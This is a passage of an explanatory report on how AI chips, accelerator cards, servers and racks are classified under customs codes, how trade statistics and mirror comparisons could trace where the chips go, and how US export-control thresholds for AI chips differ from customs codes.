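# Customs Codes for AI Chips and Servers, and What Trade Statistics Can Show About Where the Chips Go

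## How goods are declared at borders and turned into trade statistics

A customs code is the number under which a trader declares goods at a border. Customs officers use it to work out the duty, and a statistical office later adds up the declarations under each code to produce the country's trade figures. The hardware that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems goes through the same procedure as other goods. Every declared shipment of it has a code, a value and a partner country, whether it is a single processor or a cabinet that weighs more than a tonne.

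These shipments have grown large enough to affect national totals. Michael Waugh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, estimates that AI-related goods made up 23 percent of US imports in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2023 (Axios, *The AI boom's hidden cost*, 2026). Roughly half of that was computing hardware, and the rest was other data center equipment, such as cooling and electrical systems.

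Any figure for trade in AI goods depends on which codes are counted, because the international list has no code specifically for them. The World Trade Organization treats about 100 product lines as AI-related, and together they make up about 15 percent of world merchandise trade. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), by de Soyres, Haag and colleagues at the US Federal Reserve Board, uses only three codes and puts the share at roughly 2 percent.

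### The hardware, from chip to rack

Companies make AI hardware in stages, often in different countries, and trade it at each stage. It begins as a bare chip, a piece of silicon that a manufacturer such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) cuts from a wafer. The best-known AI chips are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the US company Nvidia, which were first designed to draw images but also suit the arithmetic of AI. A packaging plant then mounts the chip beside stacks of fast memory on a shared base and encloses them as one component.

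Next, a factory solders the package to a circuit board along with the circuits that supply its power. The product is an accelerator card if it slots into an ordinary computer, or an accelerator module if it bolts onto a larger board with several others. Nvidia's HGX baseboard, one of these larger boards, holds the AI chips and the links between them. Adding general-purpose processors (CPUs), storage, network connections, fans and a case to the baseboard makes an AI server.

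A rack joins many such computers into a single system. A US customs ruling of March 2026, which the commercial tariff site TariffLens quotes, describes one model, the GB300 NVL72, as 18 trays with two CPUs and four GPUs in each. Its 72 GPUs could cross a border as loose packages, as trays or as one finished rack, so the declared quantity could be 72, 18 or 1.

### One server, two declarations

In an invented example, a factory near Taipei builds a server with eight accelerators and sells it for $300,000 to a company with a data center in Texas. The server ships with a commercial invoice, a packing list and an air waybill, which are the standard documents for shipments to or from Taiwan, according to the International Trade Administration's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide*. The exporter or its customs broker uses these documents to fill in an export declaration.

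Box 9 of Taiwan's export declaration form records the country of final destination, which Taiwan uses in its trade statistics. People fill in the box manually and can make mistakes. VATupdate's *Ensuring Accurate Export Destination Declarations for Reliable Trade Statistics in Taiwan* (2025), a summary of a finance ministry notice, mentions exporters who confuse countries with similar names or hit a neighbouring key when typing the country code.

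When the server arrives, the buyer files an import declaration with US customs. The buyer works largely from the same invoice, but picks a code from the US tariff schedule and also states where the server was made. Two governments now have records of the same server, filed by different parties.

Seven entries on these forms matter for tracing AI chips:

- the customs code;
- a description of the goods in words;
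- the value;
- the quantity;
- the weight;
- the country of origin, where the goods were made or last substantially transformed;
- the partner country, to which or from which they travelled.

Customs authorities collect detailed information about imports and exports. The General Administration of Customs of China's *进出口货物申报项目录入指南* (2018), a guide to completing the electronic form, covers 105 items, 29 of them for inspection and quarantine. In Taiwan, the Executive Yuan Gazette's *進口報單申報事項更正審核依據表* sets out how customs officers judge requests to correct an import declaration. Its first two entries are the importer's name, address and registration number, and the seller's name, address and country code. An importer who wants to change the seller's details must provide evidence such as the invoice, bank records or a bill of lading. A customs authority that doubts a declaration can therefore check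 records like these and contact the importer or seller.

### The Harmonized System

The codes on the Taiwanese and US forms should begin with the same six digits. Those digits come from the Harmonized System (HS), an international list of goods that the intergovernmental World Customs Organization (WCO) maintains. According to the WCO's *What is the Harmonized System (HS)?*, more than 200 countries and economies base their tariffs and trade statistics on the list, which covers over 98 percent of the merchandise in international trade.

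The list is hierarchical, and the WCO's *Harmonized System* (2024) explains how to read a code from left to right. The first two digits give the chapter, of which there are 96. Chapter 84 covers machinery, including AI servers, boilers and nuclear reactors, while chapter 85 covers electrical equipment, including chips. The first four digits give the heading. Heading 84.71 covers computers, under the name "automatic data processing machines". All six digits give the subheading, of which there are over 5,600. In 8471.50, the 5 identifies one branch of the heading and the 0 means that the branch is not divided further. In 8542.31, the 3 identifies integrated circuits and the 1 identifies the processors and controllers among them.

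Three headings matter most for AI hardware. The table gives their official wording from the Canadian schedule, CBSA's *Customs Tariff* (2026), and from the US schedule, which the US International Trade Commission (USITC) publishes. Ellipses mark omitted text.

| Code | Official wording | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| 84.71 | Automatic data processing machines and units thereof; … | Computers and their units |
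| 8471.50 | Processing units, other than those of subheading 8471.41 or 8471.49, … | The box that does the computing, with or without storage |
| 8471.80 | Other units of automatic data processing machines | Other units that work as part of a computer |
| 84.73 | Parts and accessories … suitable for use solely or principally with machines of … | Parts made only or mainly for computers and other office machines |
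| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of the machines of heading 84.71 | Computer parts, including circuit boards |
| 85.42 | Electronic integrated circuits | Chips |
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers, whether or not combined with memories, … | Processor chips |
| 8542.32 | Memories | Memory chips |

Legal rules and customs rulings determine which of these codes a board, server or rack receives, and the right code is not always obvious.

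Countries can add their own distinctions after the sixth digit, for tariffs or other purposes, according to *HS*, a short definition by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The European Union uses eight digits, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised System*; Canada and the United States use ten. Taiwan uses ten plus a check digit, as shown in its central bank's *進口同意書欄位填寫說明（範例）*, a guide to the form for importing banknotes and coins.

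The extra digits mostly preserve distinctions from an earlier period of computing, though they could single out AI hardware. Canada and the United States both divide 8471.50 into processing units with a cathode-ray tube and all others, so a server with eight top-end accelerators falls into the same line as an ordinary file server. The US schedule is more detailed for chips. It divides 8542.31 into 13 lines, including one for GPUs (8542.31.00.40). But its highest line for dynamic memory is "over 1 gigabit", a capacity that ordinary memory chips passed many years ago.

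The GPU line is a misleading place to count AI chips. De Soyres and colleagues point out that US imports under it are far below what TSMC's output of Nvidia chips would suggest. They consider it plausible that most GPUs are already inside a card or a server when they leave for the United States, and so enter under the code for that larger product.

Some customs codes also have no unit of quantity. The Canadian schedule counts goods by item in every line of heading 84.71, but it sets no unit for the lines of 8473.30, computer parts. Import figures for circuit boards under that code therefore don't show how many boards came in.

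The WCO amends the HS only about every five years because drafting, translation and national legislation take time. The seventh edition, now in force, brought 351 sets of amendments, according to the WCO's *Amendments to the HS Nomenclature*. That edition took effect on 1 January 2022, nine months before the United States issued its first broad export controls on AI chips.

### From declarations to published figures

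Each month a national statistical office (in the United States, the Census Bureau) adds up the customs declarations that have the same code and the same partner country. The invented server is then no longer listed separately, only counted in a total. According to the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data*, the United States imported $8.94 billion of goods from Taiwan under 8471.50 in July 2025. A $300,000 server would be about one thirty-thousandth of that total.

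National offices then send their figures to the UN Statistics Division, which combines them in UN Comtrade, the usual source for comparing many countries. These data are less detailed than national figures because most international trade data stop at six digits. The US line for GPUs, for example, is merged into 8542.31, which also includes 8-bit controllers like those used in washing machines.

The next table sets out how much of the original declaration is left at each step.

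| Entry | Declaration | Monthly national statistics | UN Comtrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Full national code | Often the full national code | Six digits |
| Description | The exporter's or importer's own words, sometimes with the model | Official wording of the code | Official wording of the subheading |
| Value | This shipment | Sum of all shipments in the cell | The same sum, in US dollars |
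| Quantity and weight | This shipment | Sums, where the office publishes them | Sums, where the country reports them |
| Countries | Origin and partner, in separate boxes | Usually one country per flow | Usually one country per flow |
| Buyer and seller | Names and addresses | None | None |
| Export licence | Details, where the goods need a licence | None | None |

Published trade statistics omit the entries in customs declarations that would identify a chip and its owner, largely because a trader's customers and prices are commercial secrets. Many statistical offices also hide or merge figures that would reveal one company's business. The government that collected the declarations keeps the full entries, so it can find out much more than an outside researcher can.

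### The mirror comparison

Because both ends of a shipment produce a record, anyone can set one country's exports beside its partner's imports. This is a mirror comparison, and the difference between the two figures is the mirror gap. Here is an invented case for one code and one month:

| Record | Value |
|---|---|
| Country A's exports to country B | $500 million |
| Country B's imports from country A | $650 million |

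The mirror gap is $150 million, which may have an innocent explanation. Country B may include freight and insurance in its values while country A leaves them out, or part of the cargo may have left in one month and arrived in the next. The two customs services may also put the same machine under different codes. Taiwan and the United States evidently do this, since their July 2025 records for three AI-related codes each totaled about $13 billion but showed very different amounts under each code. A gap can also mean that someone declared a false destination or description.

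The method relies on the two records being independent, but they are only partly so. Different people file them with different governments under different laws, though both filers usually start from the seller's invoice. If that invoice misdescribes the goods, the same error can enter both sets of statistics and leave no discrepancy between them.

### Why customs data attract anyone checking on chips

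To restrict AI chips, governments use a separate classification system of export-control categories. Each category covers goods defined by their technical performance, and exporters need a licence to send those goods to certain destinations. The US categories are 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for the computers that contain them. Both are based on measures such as total processing performance (TPP), a figure for a chip's speed that the customs codes in the table above do not include.

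If a state declares how many advanced accelerators it holds, perhaps under an international agreement, or denies that restricted chips have reached it, outsiders have few ways to check. Public lists of large AI computing clusters exist, but de Soyres and colleagues note that the one they use, from the research group Epoch AI, covers an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity and that its figures for China are lower bounds.

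Customs data cover much more. The law requires traders to declare their goods, nearly every country compiles the results, and the series began years before anyone thought of using them to look for AI chips. Only a few places make the most advanced chips, so most states must import them, and a declared import normally also appears in another government's records. A state that wants to hide its purchases can leave them out of its own statistics, but it cannot remove them from Taiwan's.

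Customs authorities have long used the codes this way. The WCO lists the "monitoring of controlled goods" among the purposes of the HS, and it recommends that members add national subheadings to monitor trade in particular commodities. Even without such subheadings, an analyst may notice that a country is importing far more servers than its known data centers could hold, or that its reported exports to a neighbor do not appear in the neighbor's imports. Either observation narrows the search to a route, a code and a few months of declarations, though neither proves that restricted chips were diverted.

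## Which customs code a chip, board, server or rack receives

An Nvidia GPU can cross a border under at least five different subheadings, depending on how much of a computer it has been built into. Customs officers may correct the code on a declaration, and an importer who is unsure of the code can ask for a ruling in advance. In the United States, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) issues these rulings as public letters, which show in detail how officials apply the codes to AI hardware. The letters are limited as evidence because CBP relies on the importer's description of the goods and each letter covers only the facts in the request.

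The table gives the usual code for goods that arrive at each stage of manufacture.

| Goods as they arrive | Usual code | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged AI chip, with or without memory inside | 8542.31 | The pieces form one inseparable component that processes data |
| Memory stack on its own | 8542.32 | The component only stores data |
| Accelerator card or module | 8473.30 in US practice; 8471.80 is arguable | Whether the board is a part of a computer or a "unit" of one |
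| AI server | 8471.50 | It is a programmable computer that lacks its own input or output unit |
| Finished rack | 8471.50 | Its computing trays |
| Network switch on its own | 8517.62 | The Chapter 84 notes exclude network equipment |

### The rules, in order

The HS includes six General Interpretative Rules. Wang (2026), in *Atlas Power LLC v. United States*, a judgment of the US Court of International Trade, explains that a court applies them in numerical order and moves to a later rule only if the earlier ones don't settle the matter. The rules that matter most for AI hardware are these:

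- Rule 1: the wording of the headings, and of the legal notes to the sections and chapters, decides the heading.
- Rule 2(a): an incomplete article counts as the complete one if, as presented at the border, it already has the complete article's "essential character". The rule also covers complete articles that arrive in pieces.
- Rule 3: if goods fit two headings, the more specific description prevails. For sets and composite goods, the component that gives the whole its essential character decides.
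- Rule 6: the same method then selects the subheading, and only subheadings at the same level compete with each other.

Under Rule 6, a classifier can consider subheading 8471.50 for a GPU board only after establishing that the board belongs in heading 84.71 (computers and their units) and not in 84.73 (parts and accessories). The board doesn't qualify for 8471.50 just because "processing unit" describes it well.

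Rule 1 brings in the legal notes. Chapters 84 and 85 form Section XVI, and Note 2 to that section deals with parts of machines. CBP quotes the 2017 text in *Protest and Application for Further Review No 3029-18-100036; Classification of Cryptocurrency Miners* (2020). Under Note 2(a), a part covered by a heading in chapter 84 or 85 goes in that heading, whatever machine it is for. This doesn't apply to headings that consist of parts, such as 84.73. Under Note 2(b), any other part goes with the machine it is solely or principally for, which for a computer part means 84.73. A GPU chip is useless outside a computer, but it goes in heading 85.42 under Note 2(a) because that heading covers integrated circuits.

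Note 6 to Chapter 84 defines a computer. In the World Customs Organization's 2022 text, the machine must be capable of:

- storing its programs and the data it immediately needs to run them;
- "being freely programmed in accordance with the requirements of the user";
- performing arithmetic that the user specifies;
- running, without human help, a program that changes its own course by logical decision.

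The definition was Note 5 in earlier editions, and most of the older rulings cite it by that number. The USITC schedule now also lists it as Note 6.

Note 6(C) defines a unit of a computer system. A unit must be of a kind used solely or principally in such a system, connect to the central processing unit directly or through other units, and accept or deliver data in a form the system can use. Units shipped separately fall under heading 84.71. Note 6(D) excludes printers, monitors, network equipment and a few other goods, even if they meet all those conditions. Note 6(E) excludes machines that contain or work with a computer but perform a specific function other than data processing.

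Note 12(b) to Chapter 85 defines an integrated circuit and gives heading 85.42 precedence over nearly every other heading. The WCO's Explanatory Notes on each heading do not bind US courts, though Wang describes them as generally indicative of the right reading.

### Chips and memory

A bare GPU die goes in 8542.31 because it processes data and is a "monolithic" integrated circuit, meaning that all its circuit elements are formed in and on one piece of semiconductor.

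A packaged AI chip is harder to classify because it holds several dies. The World Customs Organization's Note 12(b) covers two or more interconnected chips if they are "to all intents and purposes" indivisible and include no other circuit elements. A GPU package that also contains small capacitors falls outside that definition but can meet the next one, for multi-component integrated circuits. That definition allows capacitors, resistors and certain other components if everything forms a single body of the kind that factories mount on a circuit board.

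Subheading 8542.31 covers processors with or without memories, so the high-bandwidth memory inside the package doesn't change the code. When a memory stack travels alone to the packaging plant, its layers are interconnected chips that store data, which points to 8542.32. The same stack can therefore be exported from one country as memory and from the next as part of a processor, without being recorded separately. The bare processor die has the same six-digit code before and after packaging.

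A chip falls outside heading 85.42 once it is mounted on a circuit board. An older CBP ruling, which TariffLens reproduces, covered both multi-chip modules, whose components could not easily be removed and replaced, and the larger boards that carried them. CBP treated the modules as integrated circuits and described the boards, with their memory chips, connectors and other parts, as printed circuit assemblies. An accelerator card looks much more like one of these boards than like a module.

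### Is an accelerator card a part or a unit?

Once heading 85.42 is ruled out, the card has two plausible codes. It could be a part or accessory of a computer (8473.30), or one of the "other units" of a computer system (8471.80). Under Note 2(a) to Section XVI, the second possibility has to be considered first, because a card that qualifies as a unit belongs in heading 84.71 rather than 84.73, even if it is also a part in the ordinary sense.

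The card fits Note 6(C) well. Its buyers use it in computers, it plugs into a slot connected to the central processor, and it constantly exchanges data with that processor. But many simpler boards could also pass this test. If all of them counted as units, little would be left for the US tariff lines that cover printed circuit assemblies under 8473.30.

The WCO's Harmonized System Committee, where member countries settle disputed classifications, faced this problem in 2000 with a video card and a sound card for personal computers. The WCO's staff pointed out in *Classification of a Video Card, Sound Card and Software Therefor* (2000) that both cards fitted the idea of an accessory and met the conditions for a unit. The committee acknowledged that the HS does not define "accessories", as the WCO's *Possible Amendments of the Explanatory Note to Heading 84.71* (2001) records. The committee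 settled on a stricter test for units, under which an article must meet the conditions in the note, perform a data processing function and fall outside the note's exclusions. On that basis it put both cards in 8471.80, according to the WCO's *Amendments to the Compendium of Classification Opinions* (2001).

The nearest thing to an international precedent concerns a "video card" that is not a GPU. According to the draft opinion from the World Customs Organization, the card converts pictures and sound from a video recorder or camcorder into digital signals that a computer can use. The reasoning applies to AI accelerators better than the facts do, because an accelerator clearly performs a data processing function, arguably more so than a card that digitises video.

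In a note that the World Customs Organization circulated in May 2001, the United States accepted much of the proposed text on units but opposed a new paragraph for heading 84.73 because it thought the paragraph would move too many goods out of that heading.

#### US practice

CBP has treated graphics boards as computer parts since at least January 1996. *The tariff classification of a computer enhancement board from Hong Kong* (1996), ruling 818679, concerned the AccelR8, a plug-in board whose graphics processor worked in parallel with the computer's main processor. CBP classified it under 8473.30 as a printed circuit assembly and did not explain why it chose that code over 8471.80.

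The court's *Atlas Power* judgment of January 2026 is its most detailed ruling on a modern GPU board. Atlas Power, a cryptocurrency company, imported Nvidia CMP 170HX boards from China in late 2021. Each had a GA100 chip, the same design Nvidia used in its A100 data center accelerator, but Nvidia had disabled the graphics functions and sold the board for cryptocurrency mining. Atlas wanted code 8473.30 because certain boards under it were exempt from an extra 25 percent duty on Chinese goods. The government argued for 8543.90, a residual code for parts of electrical machines.

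Wang divided the wording of 8473.30 into three requirements. The boards had to be parts or accessories, the machine they served had to be a computer, and that had to be their sole or principal use. The boards met the first because they didn't work unless plugged into a machine with a central processor. Atlas's servers met the second because they were freely programmable. The government had argued that they could only mine cryptocurrency, but its own expert testified that Atlas could remove the operating system and install another. The boards met the third because they had no use outside a computer. Wang therefore classified them under 8473.30, though Atlas lost its claim to the exemption.

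The judgment is strong authority for choosing 8473.30 over 8543.90, but weaker authority for choosing it over 8471.80. Neither side proposed 8471.80, and although Wang wrote that the court had considered other classifications independently, the opinion contains no analysis of whether the boards meet the conditions for a unit.

Duty rates may help explain why nobody has pushed to settle whether 8473.30 or 8471.80 applies. CBP's rulings list both codes as normally duty-free, and Chinese goods under either have faced the same additional 25 percent duty. Unless an exemption covers only one of the codes, an importer gains nothing by disputing which one applies, so the difference matters much more to statisticians than to most importers.

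#### Rulings that point the other way

Some of CBP's decisions are hard to reconcile with its treatment of cards. SambaNova, a US maker of AI hardware, asked about a rack-mounted box that connects to a host server and speeds up its AI calculations. In *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022), ruling N328827, CBP said that a working version would meet the definition of a unit. But the box arrived without memory and interface cards and could not operate, so CBP classified it under 8473.30. By that reasoning, a complete accelerator can be a unit even though it depends on a host computer. It is not clear why a complete accelerator card should be treated differently just because it sits inside the host's case.

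CBP's first version of the SambaNova ruling, N328251 (2022), described a chassis that arrived without its two AI processors. CBP replaced it eleven days later because the chassis had in fact included them. Both versions assigned the code 8473.30.5100, so even at ten digits, US import statistics would put the chassis in the same line with or without its AI processors.

CBP's rulings diverge further on goods in their own housing. *The tariff classification of a graphics accelerator, software, and interface cards* (1996) covered a Hitachi graphics accelerator in a small cabinet that stood beside a personal computer. CBP called it a unit and classified it in 8471.80, largely because it converted signals for a monitor. *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025) covered the AORUS RTX 5090 AI Box, an external GPU for games, design work and AI. It too attaches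 to a host computer and has outputs for displays, but CBP classified it in 8473.30 without explaining why.

A ruling on docking stations suggests how an importer might argue for classifying GPUs under 8471.80. In *The tariff classification of docking stations from China* (2019), CBP rejected the importer's proposed code, 8473.30, because the Explanatory Notes to heading 84.71 describe units that connect a processor to other devices, as a docking station does. *Amendments to the Explanatory Notes to Be Made by Corrigendum* (2000), a WCO text for the same Explanatory Notes, lists "additions which enhance the processing power of the central processing unit", which is a fair description of an accelerator card. If that wording is still in force, the docking station argument applies to GPUs too.

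#### Cards outside the United States

Two British rulings put plug-in cards under 8471.80. HMRC, the British tax and customs authority, chose that code for a video capture and playback card in *Information for ruling 600014795* (2026), citing Note 6(C) and the WCO's opinions. It chose the same code for a PCI Express card with a cable kit in *Information for ruling 600009062* (2023), citing Note 2(a) to Section XVI and, for the kit, the essential character test in Rule 3(b). Neither product was an accelerator, but the 2023 ruling uses the same reasoning that would put an accelerator under 8471.80. According to the trade-data site Treayo, Thailand has a national tariff line under 8471.80 specifically for sound cards or video cards, though a commercial site is weak evidence on tariff law.

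The wording of the notes favors 8471.80 for a finished accelerator card. A US importer would still have good reason to declare 8473.30, because thirty years of rulings on boards and now a court judgment support it. Two careful customs brokers in different countries could therefore choose different codes for the same card, which may be one reason Taiwanese and US statistics disagree about AI hardware.

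### Servers

An ordinary AI server qualifies as a computer of heading 84.71 under Note 6(A) because it runs whatever software its owner installs and has its own processors and memory. Rule 6 then governs the choice among subheadings 8471.50, 8471.41 and 8471.49. Subheading 8471.41 covers computers with a central processing unit and an input and output unit in the same housing. Subheading 8471.49 covers "systems", which under a subheading note must include at least a central processing unit, an input unit such as a keyboard and an output unit such as a monitor.

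Data center servers normally ship without keyboards or screens, so they fall under 8471.50. A supplier who sent a server with a keyboard and monitor as one system could have grounds to declare 8471.49, although the extra equipment would be a trivial share of the value.

CBP's *The tariff classification of a data processing server from Poland* (2026), a typical ruling, classified the Dell PowerEdge R7625 under 8471.50. The server has one or two central processors and room for up to six GPUs, and CBP did not ask how many GPUs the importer would install.

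HMRC has used a different code, 8471.90, for two rack-mounted machines. *Information for ruling 600012079* (2024) applied it to a two-socket rack server in December 2024, and *Information for ruling 600012555* (2025) applied it in March 2025 to a box of three Intel-based computers that stored and managed backups. A day after the first ruling, HMRC put a tower workstation in 8471.50, in *Information for ruling 600012082* (2024).

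The rack server decision is hard to defend. UNCTAD's *ICT goods categories and composition (HS 2022)* (2025) reproduces the official wording of 8471.90, which covers magnetic and optical readers, machines that transcribe data in coded form, and data processing machines not specified elsewhere. A server with its own processors seems to belong in 8471.50, and HMRC doesn't explain in its brief justification why that code doesn't apply. But the rulings are valid for three years, so British import figures for 8471.50 could miss some AI servers if other importers follow the same approach.

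#### When a box full of GPUs is not a computer

A machine can fall outside heading 84.71 because it doesn't meet the requirement of free programming. In H310388, the cryptocurrency ruling that quotes the note on parts, CBP held that the Pandaminer B3 Plus was not a computer. The machine was a case with a control board, fans and eight Nvidia GTX 1060 graphics cards. Its owner could choose between cryptocurrencies but couldn't install or remove programs, and it had little storage and no way to connect a drive.

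The Pandaminer was also not a computer part, because after setup it performed its calculations without help from another machine. CBP put it in 8543.70, among electrical machines with functions of their own. The result differed from *Atlas Power* because of the equipment around the GPUs. Atlas's boards went into servers whose operating system the owner could replace, while the Pandaminer was closed. A sealed AI appliance that ran only its maker's software might raise the same question.

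The European Commission's *Classifying computers and software* advises that goods classified as computers must run standard operating software, handle tasks such as word processing, and contain a hard disk drive. Read literally, the last condition would exclude a server that has no hard disk and loads its software over a network. For storage, the legal note requires only that the machine can store its programs and the data it immediately needs.

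### Racks and switches

On 31 March 2026, CBP classified Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a finished AI rack with 72 GPUs, in ruling N359764, *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026). The importer, Pegatron, proposed subheading 8471.50, and CBP agreed in a single sentence. Most of the letter covers other matters, including the rack's country of origin, which CBP found to be Taiwan despite assembly in Mexico.

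The ruling puts a finished rack's computing trays, cooling, power module and networking equipment under one code, 8471.50, when the rack enters the United States. CBP also placed the separate trays in 8471.50 when they arrive in Mexico for assembly, so a finished rack and just one of its 18 trays have the same subheading.

CBP did not discuss 8471.49, the code for systems. The rack would be hard to fit into the tariff's definition of a system, which is narrower than the everyday meaning, because it has no keyboard, screen or similar equipment. CBP also did not discuss whether the networking equipment needed its own code, evidently because that equipment was an integral part of the rack.

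A network switch that arrives on its own goes in 8517.62, which covers switching and routing equipment. Even if it meets every condition for a unit of a computer system, it can't go in heading 84.71, because Note 6(D) excludes equipment for sending or receiving data when the importer presents it separately. It therefore adds to recorded imports of telecommunications equipment, although the same switch would add to imports of computers if it arrived inside a GB300 rack.

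Classification is a little less certain for the special switches that connect GPUs within a rack, because they link processors rather than separate computers on an ordinary office network. But the exclusion covers apparatus for transmitting data in general, and networks are only one of its examples.

### Incomplete goods and split shipments

Rule 2(a) matters because much AI hardware travels between factories before it is finished. In a 2002 letter reproduced by TariffLens, for example, CBP found that two motherboards without a central processor lacked the essential character of a finished processing unit, so it classified them in 8473.30.

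In July 2026, CBP classified another motherboard under 8471.50 in ruling N362742, *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2026). That board had a combined CPU and GPU from the US company AMD, 32 gigabytes of memory, and circuits for networking and storage. CBP called the combined processor "the critical component".

A board with a processor may still not count as a computer. In *The tariff classification of a modular CPU card from Ireland*, CBP considered a card that had a processor but no main memory and no controllers for a keyboard, display or disk. The card could not work as a processing unit until it was joined to a baseboard, so CBP classified it under 8473.30. Together, the rulings suggest that US customs treats a board as a computer once it has a central processor, working memory and some way to exchange data with other devices.

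#### A tray without a power supply

Under that test, a computing tray without a power supply is probably still a computer. The 2026 motherboard had circuits to manage power but, judging by CBP's description, no power supply of its own. The GB300 trays support the same conclusion, because the Mexican factory installs them before adding the rack's power module.

Some evidence points the other way. CBP put two partially complete Hitachi servers in 8473.30 in *The tariff classification of incomplete data processing server units from Japan* (2005). It also put the SambaNova chassis there, because the chassis could not operate without its missing components. A tray without power can't operate either, so an importer who took CBP's wording in the SambaNova ruling literally could classify the tray in 8473.30. The better reading is that memory is part of what makes a machine a computer, whereas every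 electrical machine needs a power supply, though CBP has not explained it in those terms.

#### A baseboard with eight GPUs

A baseboard with eight GPUs, such as Nvidia's HGX, is harder to classify. It may hold most of the value of an AI server, but it has no central processor and can't run an operating system, so it is not a computer under Note 6(A). The treatment of the modular CPU card and the *Atlas Power* boards suggests 8473.30, since each needed a host to work.

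CBP's remark that a complete SambaNova accelerator would be a unit suggests 8471.80 for the baseboard, which has memory inside its GPU packages and, once connected to a host, processes data as the WCO committee's test requires. US importers would probably still use 8473.30, and would then have to choose the last four digits. CBP classified the Atlas boards as printed circuit assemblies (8473.30.1180) despite their aluminium enclosures, but it considered the SambaNova chassis, with its power supplies and fans, more than a circuit board. A bare baseboard with its heat sinks looks closer to the Atlas boards.

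#### A server with its accelerators in another box

When a server's accelerators are packed separately, the code depends on whether the importer presents everything together. Suppose the eight accelerator cards in the invented $300,000 server bound for Texas account for $240,000 of its price. If the server and the cards arrive in one consignment, customs can treat them as a complete server in pieces under Rule 2(a), and the whole $300,000 goes under 8471.50. Any cards beyond the eight would need their own code.

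If the cards arrive a month later, or come from a different supplier, the importer declares them separately. The server is still a computer because it has its central processors and memory, so its $60,000 goes under 8471.50. The cards' $240,000 goes under 8473.30, or under 8471.80 in a country that regards the cards as units. Both ways of shipping are lawful, and the data center ends up with the same machine. But when the cards are declared separately, an analyst who followed only 8471.50 would record one fifth of the machine's value, and the code would not show that the server arrived with eight empty slots.

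## Why customs codes do not match export-control categories

The ordinary customs code for a card or server doesn't depend on how fast its chips are. A graphics card has the same code whether it can train a large language model or only run a game. US export controls on AI chips start from speed, then add conditions on the chip's size, market, buyer and use. Exporters therefore classify the same card twice, once for customs and once for export controls, and an analyst can infer little about the control category from the customs code.

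### How the United States defines a controlled chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, puts AI chips in category 3A090. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the full definition. BIS changed several licensing rules in November 2026, but a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists no new performance thresholds.

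The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Datasheets usually count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. An analyst can therefore normally calculate TPP by multiplying the datasheet speed by the bit length of the numbers. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

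If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. TPP must be calculated from the chip's speed on dense matrices. Many datasheets lead with a speed twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros.

The other measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The area, in square millimetres, includes every logic die with non-planar transistors, which all recent advanced chips use. This measure captures small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets the criteria in any row of this table.

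| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Both paragraphs have a large exclusion for chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers and have a TPP below 4,800. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is in the category whatever its market, though the exporter may be able to use a licence exception.

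Paragraph 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory, defined as memory with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre of package or stack area. A recent stack (HBM3) supplies about 819 gigabytes per second from roughly 120 square millimetres, or nearly 7 per square millimetre. An ordinary DDR5 memory chip has less than 0.1, yet both fall under customs code 8542.32. When the memory is in the same package as a processor, 3A090.c no longer applies if the package mainly processes data. Customs classification changes similarly, with the whole package moving to 8542.31.

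Category 4A090 covers computers and their boards and components if they contain a chip that meets the 3A090.a or 3A090.b limits. It has no separate speed test for the whole machine.

#### Five Nvidia products

The next table applies the formulas to five products, using Nvidia's published specifications and assuming that the H20 has the same die as the H100. Speeds are in trillions of dense 8-bit operations per second.

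| Product | Market | Speed | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Data centers | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | Data centers | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Below the thresholds |
| L4 | Data centers | 242.5 | 1,940 | 295 | 6.6 | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 660.6 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | 3A090.a, exception possible |
| RTX 4070 | Gaming | 233 | 1,864 | 295 | 6.3 | Outside, as a gaming card |

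The H100's total processing performance is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the main threshold. Dividing that by its die area of 814 mm² gives a performance density of 19.4.

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, and it falls 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. Nvidia disabled much of the die's computing circuitry, but the disabled area still counts in the density calculation, so the chip's density is only 2.9, just under the 3.2 that would have put it in 3A090.b.

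The L4 and the RTX 4070 use the same die design and run at almost the same speed. Both meet the second row of the thresholds. Only the L4 is controlled, because Nvidia sells it for data centers and sells the RTX 4070 for games.

All five products can cross the US border as boards or modules under 8473.30, the usual code in US practice. De Soyres and colleagues give the GeForce RTX line, which includes both gaming cards in the table, as their example for that code. A $10 million import under 8473.30 could be H100s, RTX 4070s or boards with no AI use.

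#### A line that moves

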